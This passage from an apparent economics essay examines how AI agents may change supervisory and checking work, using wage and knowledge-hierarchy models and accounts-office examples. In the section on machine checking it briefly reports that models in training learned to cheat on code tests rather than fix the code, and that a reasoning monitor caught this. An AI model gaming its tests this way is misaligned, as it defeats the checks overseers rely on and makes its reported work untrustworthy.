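The O-ring model gives the most a firm would pay to keep a worker, but competition from other workers can hold her actual pay below that. If she adds $90 an hour but plenty of others could do the same job for $25, her pay will end up much closer to $25. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) also argue, in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, that firms have most to gain from automating tasks that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. A firm would therefore gain more from automating the work of a supervisor who earns $33 an hour but could get only $28 in her next-best job than that of an equally productive supervisor who already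 earns $28.

### The supervisor's and the engineer's expert tasks

The two models agree when AI takes over easy tasks but can disagree when it takes over hard ones.

| What AI takes over | What is left | Pay in the expertise model | Value to the firm in the O-ring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor: assigning and tracking work | Reconciling, exceptions, coaching | Up | Up |
| Supervisor: reconciling as well | Exceptions, coaching | Up if exceptions are the harder task, otherwise down | Up again |
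| Senior engineer: standard code, routine debugging | Design and difficult problems | Up | Up |
| Junior engineer: writing working code | Deciding what the program should do | Down | Up |

For the accounts supervisor, the effect of automation depends on whether reconciling or handling exceptions is the expert task. Reconciling in four currencies takes years to learn. If it is the hardest thing she does, automating it opens her job to anyone who is good with people, and her pay falls. If the hardest part is judging whether a supplier is committing fraud, she loses only supporting work and her skill stays scarce. Judging fraud seems more likely to be the hardest part in an office with many unusual suppliers, and reconciling in an office where most exceptions are missing order numbers.

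Autor and Thompson's data cannot settle this, because their word-based measure of expertise works worst for people whose job is to supervise. It would probably score "reconcile" and "ledger" higher than a plain phrase such as "discuss poor performance", however hard that conversation is. Among managers and executives, jobs with higher expertise scores paid slightly less, which Autor and Thompson attribute to vague descriptions such as "prepare plans".

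The O-ring model does not fit the supervisor perfectly either. Her tasks only partly multiply each other's value, because suppliers still get paid in a week when she coaches nobody. Her employer also decides how to use the hours she saves, and could either let her study exceptions more closely or give her a second team and dismiss its supervisor. Gans points out that firms can also redraw jobs. His example is a hospital that, once AI reads its scans, must choose between one broad clinical role and two specialist ones. A company with four accounts offices could likewise send every difficult exception to one expert. That expert would become more valuable, while the four supervisors would lose the hardest part of their work.

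The time that automation frees may also be worth less than it seems if routine work keeps people good at the rest of the job. *Workflows and Automation* shows that automating the first few tasks in a linked group can add little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay productive at the tasks machines cannot do. For example, a supervisor who reconciles accounts every week learns what each supplier's bills normally look like, which helps her notice an unusual one.

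*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) predicts that automation will affect software engineers differently depending on seniority. Standard code and routine debugging are supporting tasks for senior engineers, so automating them leaves more time for design and should raise their pay. For junior engineers, writing working code was the expert task. Automating it should lower entry-level pay, though it may increase employment by opening the job to people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills.

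Much of this has already happened in senior jobs too. In the Bun rewrite, Sumner left the coding to Claude and kept the tasks that drew on his experience writing the original program. If firms stop hiring juniors to write code, future seniors will have to gain that experience some other way. Autor and Thompson expect apprenticeships, residencies and simulators to provide it if experienced workers become valuable enough.

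Changes like these may not show up in wage records. Gans describes an engineer who saves time on documentation and spends it refining a tool he enjoys working on. In *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, Gans shows formally that two such jobs can cost an employer the same in wages while differing in hours and mix of tasks.

### If automation does not stop partway

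In both models, people become more valuable because they keep some necessary task. Autor and Thompson assume this by giving every occupation generic tasks that no machine can do, but their data contain exceptions. They had to leave typists, bank tellers and mail carriers out of their analysis of routine work because every listed task in those jobs was routine, so removing the routine tasks would have left nothing to measure. Telephone operators and three groups of machine operators lost so many jobs that Autor and Thompson reran their employment estimates without those occupations. The pattern they found therefore describes jobs that computers partly automated, and it is a poor guide to jobs that AI could automate completely.

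Firms also have a stronger reason to automate the last task than any earlier one. Automating a fifth of the supervisor's work saves some of her time, but the firm may struggle to turn that into lower spending. Automating the final fifth saves her entire salary and benefits, about $100,000 a year. Imas concludes that jobs with few tasks, such as long-haul truck driving, are at more risk than their exposure scores suggest, and that a consultant with seven or eight connected tasks is at less risk than the scores suggest. A reader of that article drew a harsher conclusion for office workers, that they will become more and more valuable until they suddenly stop being valuable.

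*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps and shows that a firm may give AI even a step at which people have the advantage, if AI already does the steps around it. Suppose an agent matches an invoice to its order, a person judges whether a price difference is acceptable, and the agent then schedules the payment. The firm may lose more by waiting for the person than it would from the agent's extra mistakes. Demirer and colleagues also find that, in existing AI use, AI is more likely to do a step when it does the neighbouring ones. These results are a serious problem for the idea that a human bottleneck is secure, particularly in an office where the human judgment comes in the middle of an automated flow.

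Defenders of the view reply that automation usually stays partial for a long time and that the bottleneck moves. When reconciling takes little effort, exceptions limit how fast the office can work. When agents settle most exceptions, the limit may become deciding which new suppliers to trust or how much an agent may pay without approval. Balsinde (2026), summarizing a talk by the economists Jones and Tonetti, reports their estimate that machines have taken over about 2 percent of tasks a year since 1950. At that rate, an occupation with fifty tasks loses about one a year, which leaves people decades to adjust. However, the estimate covers a period in which programmers mostly had to write out the rules, so it cannot show that AI will take over tasks at the same pace.

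Another part of the reply is that new kinds of work appear. About 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940, and Autor and Thompson reject the idea that the world will run out of new things to be expert in. They add that new expertise usually benefits different people from those who lost the old kind. Factory workers rarely became programmers, for example, and a 55-year-old supervisor would gain little from a new occupation that hires recent graduates.

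People may not get the new tasks either. Autor and Thompson note that teams of a human and a computer were briefly the best chess players, until computers improved so much that the human no longer helped. They suggest that the same may be happening in customer service, and they take seriously a future in which human labour loses all its scarcity value. They are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will still work in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but are less certain about 2040 and 2050.

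## The view that people move into checking machine output

Even when an AI agent can do a task as well as a person, someone still has to check whether a given output is right. Some researchers expect this to become the main human job, because the effort needed to produce work is falling much faster than the effort needed to check it. An agent might reconcile a thousand supplier accounts overnight, while a supervisor who spends ten minutes on each would need about a month to check them all.

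Checking could become the main human job and still employ few people. If the accounts office does 5,000 reconciliations a year at half an hour each, the work takes 2,500 hours. If an agent does them and the supervisor spends ten minutes checking each one, she works about 830 hours. All the human work is then checking, but it takes only a third of the time, so the number of reconciliations would have to triple to keep everyone busy.

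### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn this view into a formal model. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) They order all tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate and give each task i two costs. In the simpler version of the model these are:

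Cost to automate = i / K

Cost to verify = w × t / S

K is computing power combined with the knowledge that AI can draw on, w is the wage, S is the checker's experience, and t is the time it takes for an error to show. That time can be milliseconds for a programming error caught by a compiler, or years for a bad investment. A firm automates a task if automating it costs less than the wage. It can afford to verify the result if verification costs less than B, the most it will pay for checking.

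More computing lowers the cost of automating every task but doesn't change the cost of verifying the results. Verification gets cheaper only if checkers gain experience or errors appear sooner. Suppose the accounts supervisor, at $48 an hour, has an experience score of 4, where a novice has 1. If an error in a reconciliation takes half an hour to find, verifying it costs her employer $6, compared with $24 for a novice at the same wage. If a badly chosen supplier's faults take 200 working hours to appear, verifying that choice costs $2,400.

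The second figure looks odd because she does not spend those 200 hours checking. Catalini and colleagues reply that she is responsible for the decision until the outcome is known, and that the firm pays her to bear that risk. But then the cost should depend on how likely an error is and how much the firm would lose from it, and their formula includes neither. She can also have fifty supplier decisions open at once. The model therefore probably overstates the cost of verifying low-risk decisions whose outcomes take a long time to become known.

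### Four kinds of work

The two costs divide work into four zones. In the accounts office they might look like this:

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Reconciling the ledger with a bank statement |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Judging whether a new supplier will prove reliable |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Searching a storeroom for goods missing from a delivery |
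| Pure tacit | No | No | Building trust among the clerks |

Catalini and colleagues define a "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify. This measure can greatly understate the risk. If agents can cheaply do 60 percent of tasks and people can affordably verify 50 percent, the gap is 10 points. But if only 35 percent of tasks meet both conditions, firms can cheaply automate another 25 percent that they cannot afford to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that these tasks drive the risk.

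Their forecast for ordinary supervisors is bleaker than a move into checking. Where work is easy both to automate and to verify, they expect AI to do both, wages to fall to the cost of computing, and workers to need a different occupation. They also expect firms to cut much of the middle tier of managers and coordinators. They expect the well-paid checkers to be a shrinking group of top experts who can detect hidden risks and take responsibility for them. An accounts supervisor who is mainly good at reconciling would gain little, though one who can recognise a fraudulent supplier might do well, at least for a time.

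### Output that nobody checks

When checking costs more than the budget allows, a firm can still use the output. Catalini and colleagues write the resulting harm as

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

where L is the amount of work agents do, s is the share that people can verify, and τ is how closely the agents' work matches what people intended. Suppose agents handle 10,000 payments a month, people can verify 6,000 of them, and 2 percent of payments are not what the company intended. About 80 bad payments then go through unverified. If the agents' workload doubles and the checkers' capacity stays the same, the number rises to 280. To bring it back to 80, the agents' failure rate would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.6 percent.

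The harm may stay hidden for a long time because the company's records show more payments processed at a lower cost. Catalini and colleagues give the example of Zillow Offers, a house-buying business that collapsed in 2021 after its pricing algorithm systematically overvalued homes. They fear a "Hollow Economy" in which measured output rises sharply but much of it is useless.

They also expect checkers to become scarcer. In their model, people gain experience through routine work or deliberate practice, and lose it over time. If people spend 60 percent of their time on routine work and 10 percent practising, and automation cuts the routine work to 20 percent, their experience eventually falls by 57 percent. Verification then costs 2.3 times as much. Checkers also help automate their own work, since a supervisor who records why she rejected each payment produces training data for the next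 AI model.

Catalini and colleagues have not tested their model against data. They take wages, the verification budget and the growth of computing as given, and they only sketch the parts on liability and on AI that checks AI. Their central result, that agents produce work faster than people can check it, follows from assuming that more computing power does not lower the cost to verify. In one of the extensions they sketch, AI can do the verifying, and the cost to verify falls as computing power grows, as the cost to automate does. Their definitions also favour their conclusion. When a check becomes mechanical, such as running a test on a program, they reclassify it as execution, so whatever still counts as verification needs a person.

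In another extension, as in the earlier cost condition, firms have less reason to pay for checking as models improve, unless the volume of agent work or their liability grows fast enough to offset the improvement.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in *Import AI 447*, took the paper's warning seriously but thought much of the economics was there "for the performance of theory". He also suspected AI had written some of it. The acknowledgements thank four chatbots for "scalable execution" and credit the human authors with "intent and verification".

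### Oversight without approving every action

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar forecast more calmly in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They note that most jobs involved manual labour before the Industrial Revolution. Factory workers today monitor assembly lines, program robots, manage quality checks and respond to breakdowns. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of all jobs to consist of controlling AI in this way and specifying what it should do. They say specification takes more work than people expect, as anyone who has outsourced software development knows.

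They argue that if a person must approve every action, then in most settings the approver ends up approving actions without really checking them, or the firm loses out to a less careful competitor. They prefer periodic audits, monitoring that calls in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, tight limits on what the system can access, automatic stops, and actions that people can reverse. An accounts office could let its agent schedule payments but not change a supplier's bank details, and could hold each payment for a day so that the supervisor can cancel it. Controls like these would let one supervisor oversee far more work than she could check item by item, which weakens Catalini and colleagues' claim that checking capacity can hardly grow.

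The two papers disagree about what competition will do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to favour oversight, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. They point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to reward firms that skip the checks. Who is right probably depends on who is harmed by the errors. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that mining and meatpacking companies competed by lowering safety standards, which harmed other people. A firm that pays an invoice twice loses its own money, so it has a reason to catch the error, but wrongly rejecting an invoice could ruin a small supplier and cost the firm almost nothing.

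In *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum objects to the factory comparison. People moved to mental work when machines replaced physical labor, but it is unclear where they would go once machines replace mental work too. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in effect that this will seldom happen, because people who use AI will remain about as capable as AI alone in most real-world tasks. They treat chess as an exception, and their forecast of lasting human control depends on such exceptions being rare.

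### Looking for the shift in national statistics

*From Automation-Induced Job Loss to a Supervisory Economy?* (F1000Research, 2026) proposes that people who lose work to AI could specialise in overseeing it. To test whether supervision cushions job losses, it compares unemployment in 12 countries from 2014 to 2023 with their exposure to AI and the share of their workers who are managers. The share of managers had no significant effect on unemployment, and did not significantly change the effect of AI exposure.

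That result is weak evidence about the proposal, because both measures are poor. The managers' share includes chief executives and shop managers but not office supervisors, whom the underlying international classification puts in a different group. The article had no comparable figures for China, so it uses the average share of other emerging economies. The exposure index combines fixed AI scores with each country's employment by sector, so it can rise when people leave farms for offices, whether or not anyone uses AI. In the reviews published by the journal, one reviewer approved the article, one approved it with reservations, and two did not approve it.

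*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) concludes that experiments already show the human role moving towards specification, verification and oversight, but that labour-market data barely show this shift.

### What a checker does

A checker's job includes more than looking for mistakes. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) describes Catalini's recommended arrangement as a sandwich, in which people set the goal, machines do the work, and people certify the result. In the accounts office, that involves five tasks:

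| Task | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|
| Setting the specification | Decides which payments the agent may make and which it must refer to her |
| Sampling | Chooses how many reconciliations to inspect, and which ones |
| Judging fitness for purpose | Stops a payment that matches the invoice but ignores a credit note due in January |
| Resolving exceptions | Settles an invoice that has no matching order |
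| Answering for the result | Signs off the month's accounts and explains any errors to the auditors |

Most good supervisors already do all of this for their clerks. Much of the change lies in the volume, and volume makes sampling unavoidable.

Sampling also becomes less productive as the agent improves. If 5 percent of reconciliations are wrong, a random sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one error. If 0.5 percent are wrong, she needs a sample of 598 for the same chance. At ten minutes each, that takes about 100 hours instead of ten. She would spend most of that time looking at correct work, which makes it hard to stay attentive. She can save time by concentrating on large payments and new suppliers, but then she will mostly find the kinds of error she already expects.

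### Why a high average still leaves errors to catch

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether leading models get easy questions right every time. For one question, the models had to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front with no steam rising from them. The researchers started with questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, then wrote variants that changed names or layout but kept the logic. The final test has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

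The scoring separates what a model can do from what it does reliably. A model that gets a question right in five of six attempts has a single-try accuracy of 83 percent. If the researchers draw four of the six attempts at random, at least one is always right, but all four are right only a third of the time.

The five best models averaged 96 to 98 percent correct on a single try. When given four attempts at each of the four questions in a family, they always got at least one of the sixteen answers right, but they got all sixteen right in only 85.8 percent of families on average. Visual perception errors accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers across the models, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

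If errors struck at random, a model with 97 percent accuracy would get sixteen answers in a row right only 61 percent of the time. The actual figure is much higher, which means that failures cluster in certain kinds of cases. This helps a checker who knows where the model tends to fail. For example, an accounts office that receives photographs of delivery notes with handwritten corrections should probably check those more often than typed invoices.

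These failure rates do not carry over to invoices, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had gotten wrong. Four people also answered the original question in each family, and 90.8 percent of their answers were right, which is below the best models' single-try scores on the full test. All four were right on only 86 of the 136 questions. The models' scattered errors give a firm a reason to check their output, but do not show that a human checker would catch those errors.

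### When machines do the checking

One objection is that firms will have AI do the checking too if it is the bottleneck. Kelly and colleagues did this themselves. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then reviewed those marked wrong and flagged only about 3 percent of them as possibly right. But Gemini had a reference answer or scoring guide for every question, which an accounts office seldom has for a judgment about a supplier.

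Catalini and colleagues reply that AI checkers create false confidence, because models built in similar ways have similar blind spots. Suppose an agent gets 5 percent of payments wrong. A checker that misses one error in five leaves 1 percent wrong. A checker that shares the agent's blind spots might miss four in five, leaving 4 percent wrong, yet the records would show every payment as verified. They suggest using different families of models for the work and the checking.

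Catalini and colleagues assume that errors overlap heavily but don't measure the overlap, which matters a great deal here. One of their own examples is evidence against this assumption. Researchers could see that models in training had learned to cheat on the tests for their code instead of fixing the code, because a second model was monitoring their reasoning. The paper also allows that the future may "inevitably" rely on AI to verify AI, in which case people would build the institutions that keep the AI verifiers aligned.

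Some checking needs no judgment from a person or an AI model. The million checks in Bun's test suite are one example, and formal proofs are another. Lean, a proof-checking program, confirms mechanically that every step of a proof follows. Kelly and colleagues list a Lean version of the generalized Riemann hypothesis among AI's recent advances. Catalini and colleagues call such cases "easy verification", because confirming an answer doesn't require knowing how the machine found it.

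People still have to decide what the tests should cover and make sure that a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. In the accounts office, a program can confirm that the ledger and the bank statement agree to the cent, but they will also agree if the company has paid a documented invoice for consulting work that nobody did.

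## The view that better models take over the supervising as well

A better model might also catch the invoice for consulting work that nobody did, for instance by noticing that no employee exchanged a message with the consultant. People who hold the fourth view expect AI to take over most of the exceptions and checking in this way. As AI agents get more cases right, they pass fewer to a supervisor, and a person who checks their work finds fewer errors. The supervisor's work then shrinks for the same reason the clerks' work did.

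### Knowledge hierarchies

The economic model behind this view comes from *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000), which explains why firms have layers. Usually nobody knows that an invoice needs a tax specialist until someone has tried to process it, so it can't go straight to one. It is therefore more efficient for production workers to learn the common, easy problems and pass the rest up to specialised problem solvers. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) adds that an expert can reuse the same knowledge but has limited hours, which the hierarchy saves for the problems that need them.

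Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, quote Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, who described his job in 1924 with the words "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." Their version of the model gives a formula for the span of control. Each worker solves a share z of problems alone and asks a solver about the others. Each request takes up h of the solver's time, measured against the time a worker spends on one problem. A solver with n workers therefore spends h × n × (1 − z) of her time on requests, and she is fully occupied when this equals 1:

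n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

If a reconciliation takes half an hour and a request takes the supervisor three minutes, h is 0.1. If her workers solve 90 percent of cases alone, she can support 100 of them. Real office supervisors have about eleven workers each, partly because the formula leaves out everything they do besides handling exceptions.

Now suppose AI agents do the reconciling and improve from 90 to 99 percent. Each supervisor can then handle the exceptions from 1,000 agents instead of 100, so a company with 10,000 agents needs 10 supervisors for exceptions instead of 100. To keep all 100, it would need ten times as much work, and another tenfold increase when the agents reached 99.9 percent. If the better agents halved the price of the service, sales would grow tenfold only if the elasticity of demand were about 3.3, far higher than is likely for accounts payable. In an office with 5,000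 reconciliations a year, the time a supervisor spends on exceptions would fall from 25 hours a year to two and a half.

### Basic and advanced AI

The formula treats workers and solvers as fixed groups, but people can move between them. Ide and Talamàs allow for this in a model of the whole economy, where people differ in how many problems they can solve. AI turns computing power into any number of agents with the same knowledge. Firms can use these agents as workers, as solvers or on their own. The effect on people depends on which group of them the agents resemble.

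| | Basic AI | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knows about as much as | People who did routine work | People who solved exceptions |
| Who changes role | The best routine workers become solvers | The least knowledgeable solvers return to routine work |
| Who gains | The most knowledgeable people | The most and the least knowledgeable people |
| Who loses | People close to the AI's level and, if the AI is weak, the least knowledgeable | People close to the AI's level |

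Basic AI makes routine labour cheap, so firms want more solvers to support it. The best solvers switch to supervising AI agents, which leaves the remaining human workers with less able help. Ide and Talamàs see signs of this in investment banking, where junior analysts have less contact with senior partners as AI takes over some of their tasks. They also cite a 2022 survey in which lawyers working on mergers said that automated document review had freed junior colleagues for harder work. They call this evidence anecdotal, and it concerns only basic AI.

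Advanced AI instead makes problem-solving cheap. People with little knowledge gain because they can get help with hard problems, and top experts gain because the capable agents working under them seldom need help. The accounts supervisor is probably in the group between them. Her job was to know more than her clerks, and if agents know as much as she does, the model predicts that she will go back to reconciling accounts.

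Even a supervisor who can solve more problems than the agents can lose pay as they improve. Suppose she can solve 99 percent of problems and the agents 90 percent. She can then solve nine in ten of the cases they send her. At an h of 0.1, she handles ten such cases in the time an agent spends on one problem, so she adds 9 solved problems. In the model she earns the value of all 9, because computing is so plentiful that agents earn only what they could produce alone. When the agents reach 98 percent, her span has grown from 100 to 500, but she can solve only half of the cases they send, so she adds 5. At 99 percent, the agents can solve everything she can, and supervising them adds nothing. An expert who could solve every problem would keep adding 10 until the agents could solve everything too, when even the top experts would lose pay.

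The main version of this model has no unemployment only because Ide and Talamàs assume there is more work than all people and AI agents together could do, which makes everyone worth employing at something. In an extension, they drop that assumption and let computing outgrow the work. Everyone who knows less than the AI then becomes unemployed, and the most knowledgeable people handle what the AI cannot solve. An accounts payable office is closer to the extension because its number of invoices is fairly fixed. The main version is easier to defend for the economy as a whole, at least while people keep finding uses for cheap work, such as the software rewrites.

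The results also change if AI can only give advice, whether because of technical limits or regulation. The least knowledgeable people then gain the most, because AI helps them without competing for their work. Total output is lower, because some of the computing power goes unused.

### When checking stops paying

In the knowledge hierarchy a worker who cannot solve a problem knows it and asks for help. AI agents also make mistakes without noticing, so somebody may have to check the cases they did not pass up. As with the supervisor's $8 check of a reconciliation, checking pays only if

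error rate × detection rate × loss > cost of the check

where the detection rate is the share of errors that the checker catches. Suppose a check costs $5, the checker catches 60 percent of errors, and each error that gets through costs $1,000. The check pays only if the error rate is above 5 / (0.6 × 1,000), or about 0.8 percent. If an error costs $1 million, the break-even rate falls to about 0.0008 percent, or one error in 120,000 cases.

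| Error rate | Expected saving from a $5 check, $1,000 loss | Expected saving from a $5 check, $1 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $30 | $30,000 |
| 1 percent | $6 | $6,000 |
| 0.1 percent | $0.60 | $600 |
| 0.001 percent | Under one cent | $6 |
| 0.0001 percent | Under one cent | $0.60 |

As models improve, firms therefore stop checking ordinary invoices long before they stop checking very large payments. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, a $1 million risk would justify a far more careful check than the $5 one. If that check caught the same 60 percent of errors, the firm could spend up to $600 on it, enough to buy more than twelve hours of the supervisor's time. Few payments in most offices carry that much risk, so these checks would preserve some hours of work but not many jobs.

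The rule also depends on the detection rate, which may fall when errors become rare. If the checker in the $1,000 case caught only 10 percent of errors, the break-even error rate would rise from 0.8 to 5 percent. A firm whose checker misses more errors would therefore have reason to stop checking sooner, unless it could find a better checker.

That better checker might be another model. If an AI check costs five cents and also catches 60 percent of errors, it pays at any error rate above 0.008 percent in the $1,000 case. The firm would run it first, leaving a person to look for the remaining 40 percent. Even if the person also catches 60 percent of those, the $5 human check pays only when the agents' original error rate is above about 2.1 percent. People can thus lose the checking work before machines are good enough for the firm to stop checking altogether. If the AI checker tends to miss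 the same errors the agents make, it catches less and leaves more for a person to find.

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, apply a similar comparison to whole tasks. In their model, a firm gives a task entirely to a person or to an AI agent, whichever is cheaper after counting all costs, including the risk of errors and damage to the firm's reputation. The switch can be abrupt, because a small fall in AI's cost may be enough to make it the cheaper option. The two share a task only if their costs are equal or some rule requires a minimum human share. The firm has no reason to switch back to the person if AI's full cost never rises, the person's cost stays the same, and switching is nearly free. Banerjee and colleagues are more cautious about management layers. In their model, AI flattens the firm only if the firm can remove a layer without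 raising its total cost, and they assume this condition without deriving it.

### What people earn if AI can do all essential work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) takes the fourth view to its limit. Its model assumes that computing power grows without bound and that AI with enough of it can do every kind of valuable work, including physical and social work. The paper separates "bottleneck" work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which need not. Bottleneck work may include energy production, logistics and decision-making, while supplementary work may include live performance, hospitality and crafts. In this model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, because it would make no sense to keep expanding some essential tasks while others stood still. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people.

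People still earn wages in this economy. Computing power is scarce, and a person who does a task frees the computing power that the task would have used. Their pay cannot exceed the value of that computing power. Suppose it would take $2 of computing to replace an hour of the supervisor's reconciling, $15 to replace an hour of handling exceptions, and $40 to replace an hour of calming angry suppliers in person. She would earn the most by spending all her time with suppliers, but she could earn at most $40 an hour, however rich the economy became. Since computing power keeps growing and the number of people does not, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

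Restrepo argues that total wages nevertheless end up at least as high as before AI. A group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. If that would raise total output, an efficient economy would already have moved them, so their work must be worth at least as much where they are. The argument fails if people also need land or energy to produce, because workers in the zone would have to outbid data centres for those resources. It also applies only to total wages, so a supervisor could lose half her pay while a nurse gains more than the supervisor loses.

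Restrepo's own figures suggest that labour's share might not collapse as soon as AI can do everything. He puts the capacity of all the world's computers at 10^21 operations a second, citing an estimate from 2023, and that of one human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. Eight billion brains would then have at least 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. But that gap is closing quickly, and brain capacity overstates what an office task needs, because an AI agent does not have to imitate a whole brain to reconcile an account.

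How people reach this point depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, wages adjust gradually and people have time to move to other tasks. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, a firm automates it as soon as someone finds out how. In that case, people who can do the last essential tasks earn a large scarcity premium, which disappears as soon as AI learns the last one. The second path looks more likely for office supervision, because the price of a given level of AI performance falls so fast that computing costs seldom hold a firm back for long.

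### Harder exceptions

Critics of the fourth view object that the span formula holds h fixed. They argue that agents will learn to handle the easy exceptions first, so each remaining exception will take a supervisor longer. If h rose tenfold while the share of exceptions fell tenfold, the span would not change.

Suppose that 500 of the 5,000 reconciliations a year in the earlier office example are exceptions. This time 450 are simple, such as a missing order number, and take three minutes each, while 50 are disputes that take an hour each. The supervisor spends 72.5 hours a year on them. If the agents learn to handle all the simple ones, the average time per exception rises from about nine minutes to an hour, but her total falls to 50 hours. Her possible span rises from 34 agents to 50, whereas the formula with a fixed h predicts a tenfold rise.

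If the workload stays the same and each dispute takes as long as before, the objection is therefore right about the speed of the change but wrong about its direction. With the same workload, total hours could rise only if disputes took longer, perhaps because a supervisor who no longer sees ordinary invoices needs more time to understand an unusual one. AI could also shorten disputes by gathering the contract, messages and payment history before she starts.

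### When people and machines know different things

The models so far place everyone's knowledge on one scale, so a solver can do everything her workers can and more. AI does not fit that scale well. An agent may know the tax rules of forty countries but fail to realise that a supplier's owner has just died. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) builds a second model with two kinds of knowledge, with AI better at one and people better at the other. A problem may need both. The agent tries each problem first and passes its failures to a person, who spends as long on each as she would on a new problem.

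One of their proofs illustrates this with 100 problems. Both the person and the agent can solve 10 of them, only the agent can solve 30, only the person can solve 20, and neither can solve 40. The agent passes the 60 it can't solve to the person, who solves 20 of them, or one in three. If she had worked alone on problems taken at random, she would have solved 30 percent.

Suppose the agent improves at the kind of knowledge where people were better, and learns to solve 2 of the 20 problems that only she could solve and 20 of the 40 that neither could. It now passes on 38 problems, and she solves 18 of them, or 47 percent, up from 33 percent. In the model her wage depends on her success rate, so it rises even though fewer problems need her. If the agent instead learns 4 of her 20 and 4 of the other 40, she solves 16 out of 52, or 31 percent, and her wage falls. The effect on her wage depends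 on how many of the problems the agent learns to solve are ones she would have solved, and how many would have wasted her time.

Ide and Talamàs find that this benefit disappears if people and AI can fully combine what they know. Suppose the agent can supply the tax rules and the supervisor can supply the news about the owner. Together they could already solve the cases that the agent now learns to solve alone. Every case it takes over is therefore one where she was useful, so her wage falls. Being better able to combine knowledge with AI raises wages at first, but it also means that later improvements in AI's weak areas will lower them.

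This is a good reply to the claim that better AI must make supervisors less valuable, but a weaker one to the claim that firms will need fewer of them. In the favourable example, the cases passed to a person fall from 60 to 38 in every 100, so a firm with a fixed workload needs over a third less human time. The model also requires AI to stay worse than people at something. If the agent caught up in both kinds of knowledge, the supervisor could not solve any of the cases it left her.

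### Why spans may narrow first

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, add mistakes to the knowledge hierarchy. Their firm has workers who solve the easier problems and experts who can solve all of them. AI does the easiest share r of the tasks, and workers check everything it produces and redo whatever is wrong. If checking takes a fraction v of the time needed to do a task by hand, redoing it takes a fraction q, and the error rate is e, the worker time for each problem is

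(1 − r) + r × (v + e × q)

Automation saves worker time if v + e × q is below 1. With v at 0.4 and q at 0.8, as in one of Xu and colleagues' examples, this holds for any error rate below 75 percent. If v were 0.9, meaning that checking took 90 percent as long as doing the task, the error rate would have to be below 12.5 percent. The condition becomes stricter once AI can do tasks beyond the workers' knowledge, because the firm then has to hire more knowledgeable workers to check it.

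The table applies their formulas to the same example, with an error rate of 10 percent.

| Share of tasks AI does | Workers per 1,000 problems | Experts per 1,000 problems | Workers per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 297 | 3.4 |
| 40 percent | 792 | 244 | 3.3 |
| 80 percent | 584 | 100 | 5.8 |

In this example, AI at first reduces the number of workers faster than the number of experts, so each expert oversees very slightly fewer people. Later the firm hires fewer but much more knowledgeable workers, who seldom need an expert, and each expert oversees more people. If AI becomes capable and reliable enough, the firm may employ only fully knowledgeable workers and no separate experts. The number of experts falls throughout, so company records can show fewer workers per expert while supervisors are losing their jobs.

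Xu and colleagues find the same pattern when AI instead helps workers with tasks, answers their questions in place of an expert, or helps experts answer faster. In these cases the firm responds by hiring less knowledgeable workers, who bring the experts more questions or more output to check, so the number of experts can rise for a time. With values from another of their examples and a 10 percent error rate, AI that helps workers raises the number of experts by up to 10 percent. The number does not fall below its starting level until AI can handle almost nine tenths of the problems that workers could not solve alone.

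That would let senior staff keep their work for a while, but Xu and colleagues have not tested the prediction against data. They also assume that people check all of AI's work however rare its errors become, reasoning that a single error can cost far more than the task is worth. This is reasonable for a law firm's contracts or a bank's accounts. Under the break-even rule, however, a firm has reason to stop checking $1,000 invoices once errors fall below about one in 120, and the experts who checked them would lose that work much earlier than Xu and colleagues predict.

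## Are software and administrative jobs shrinking?

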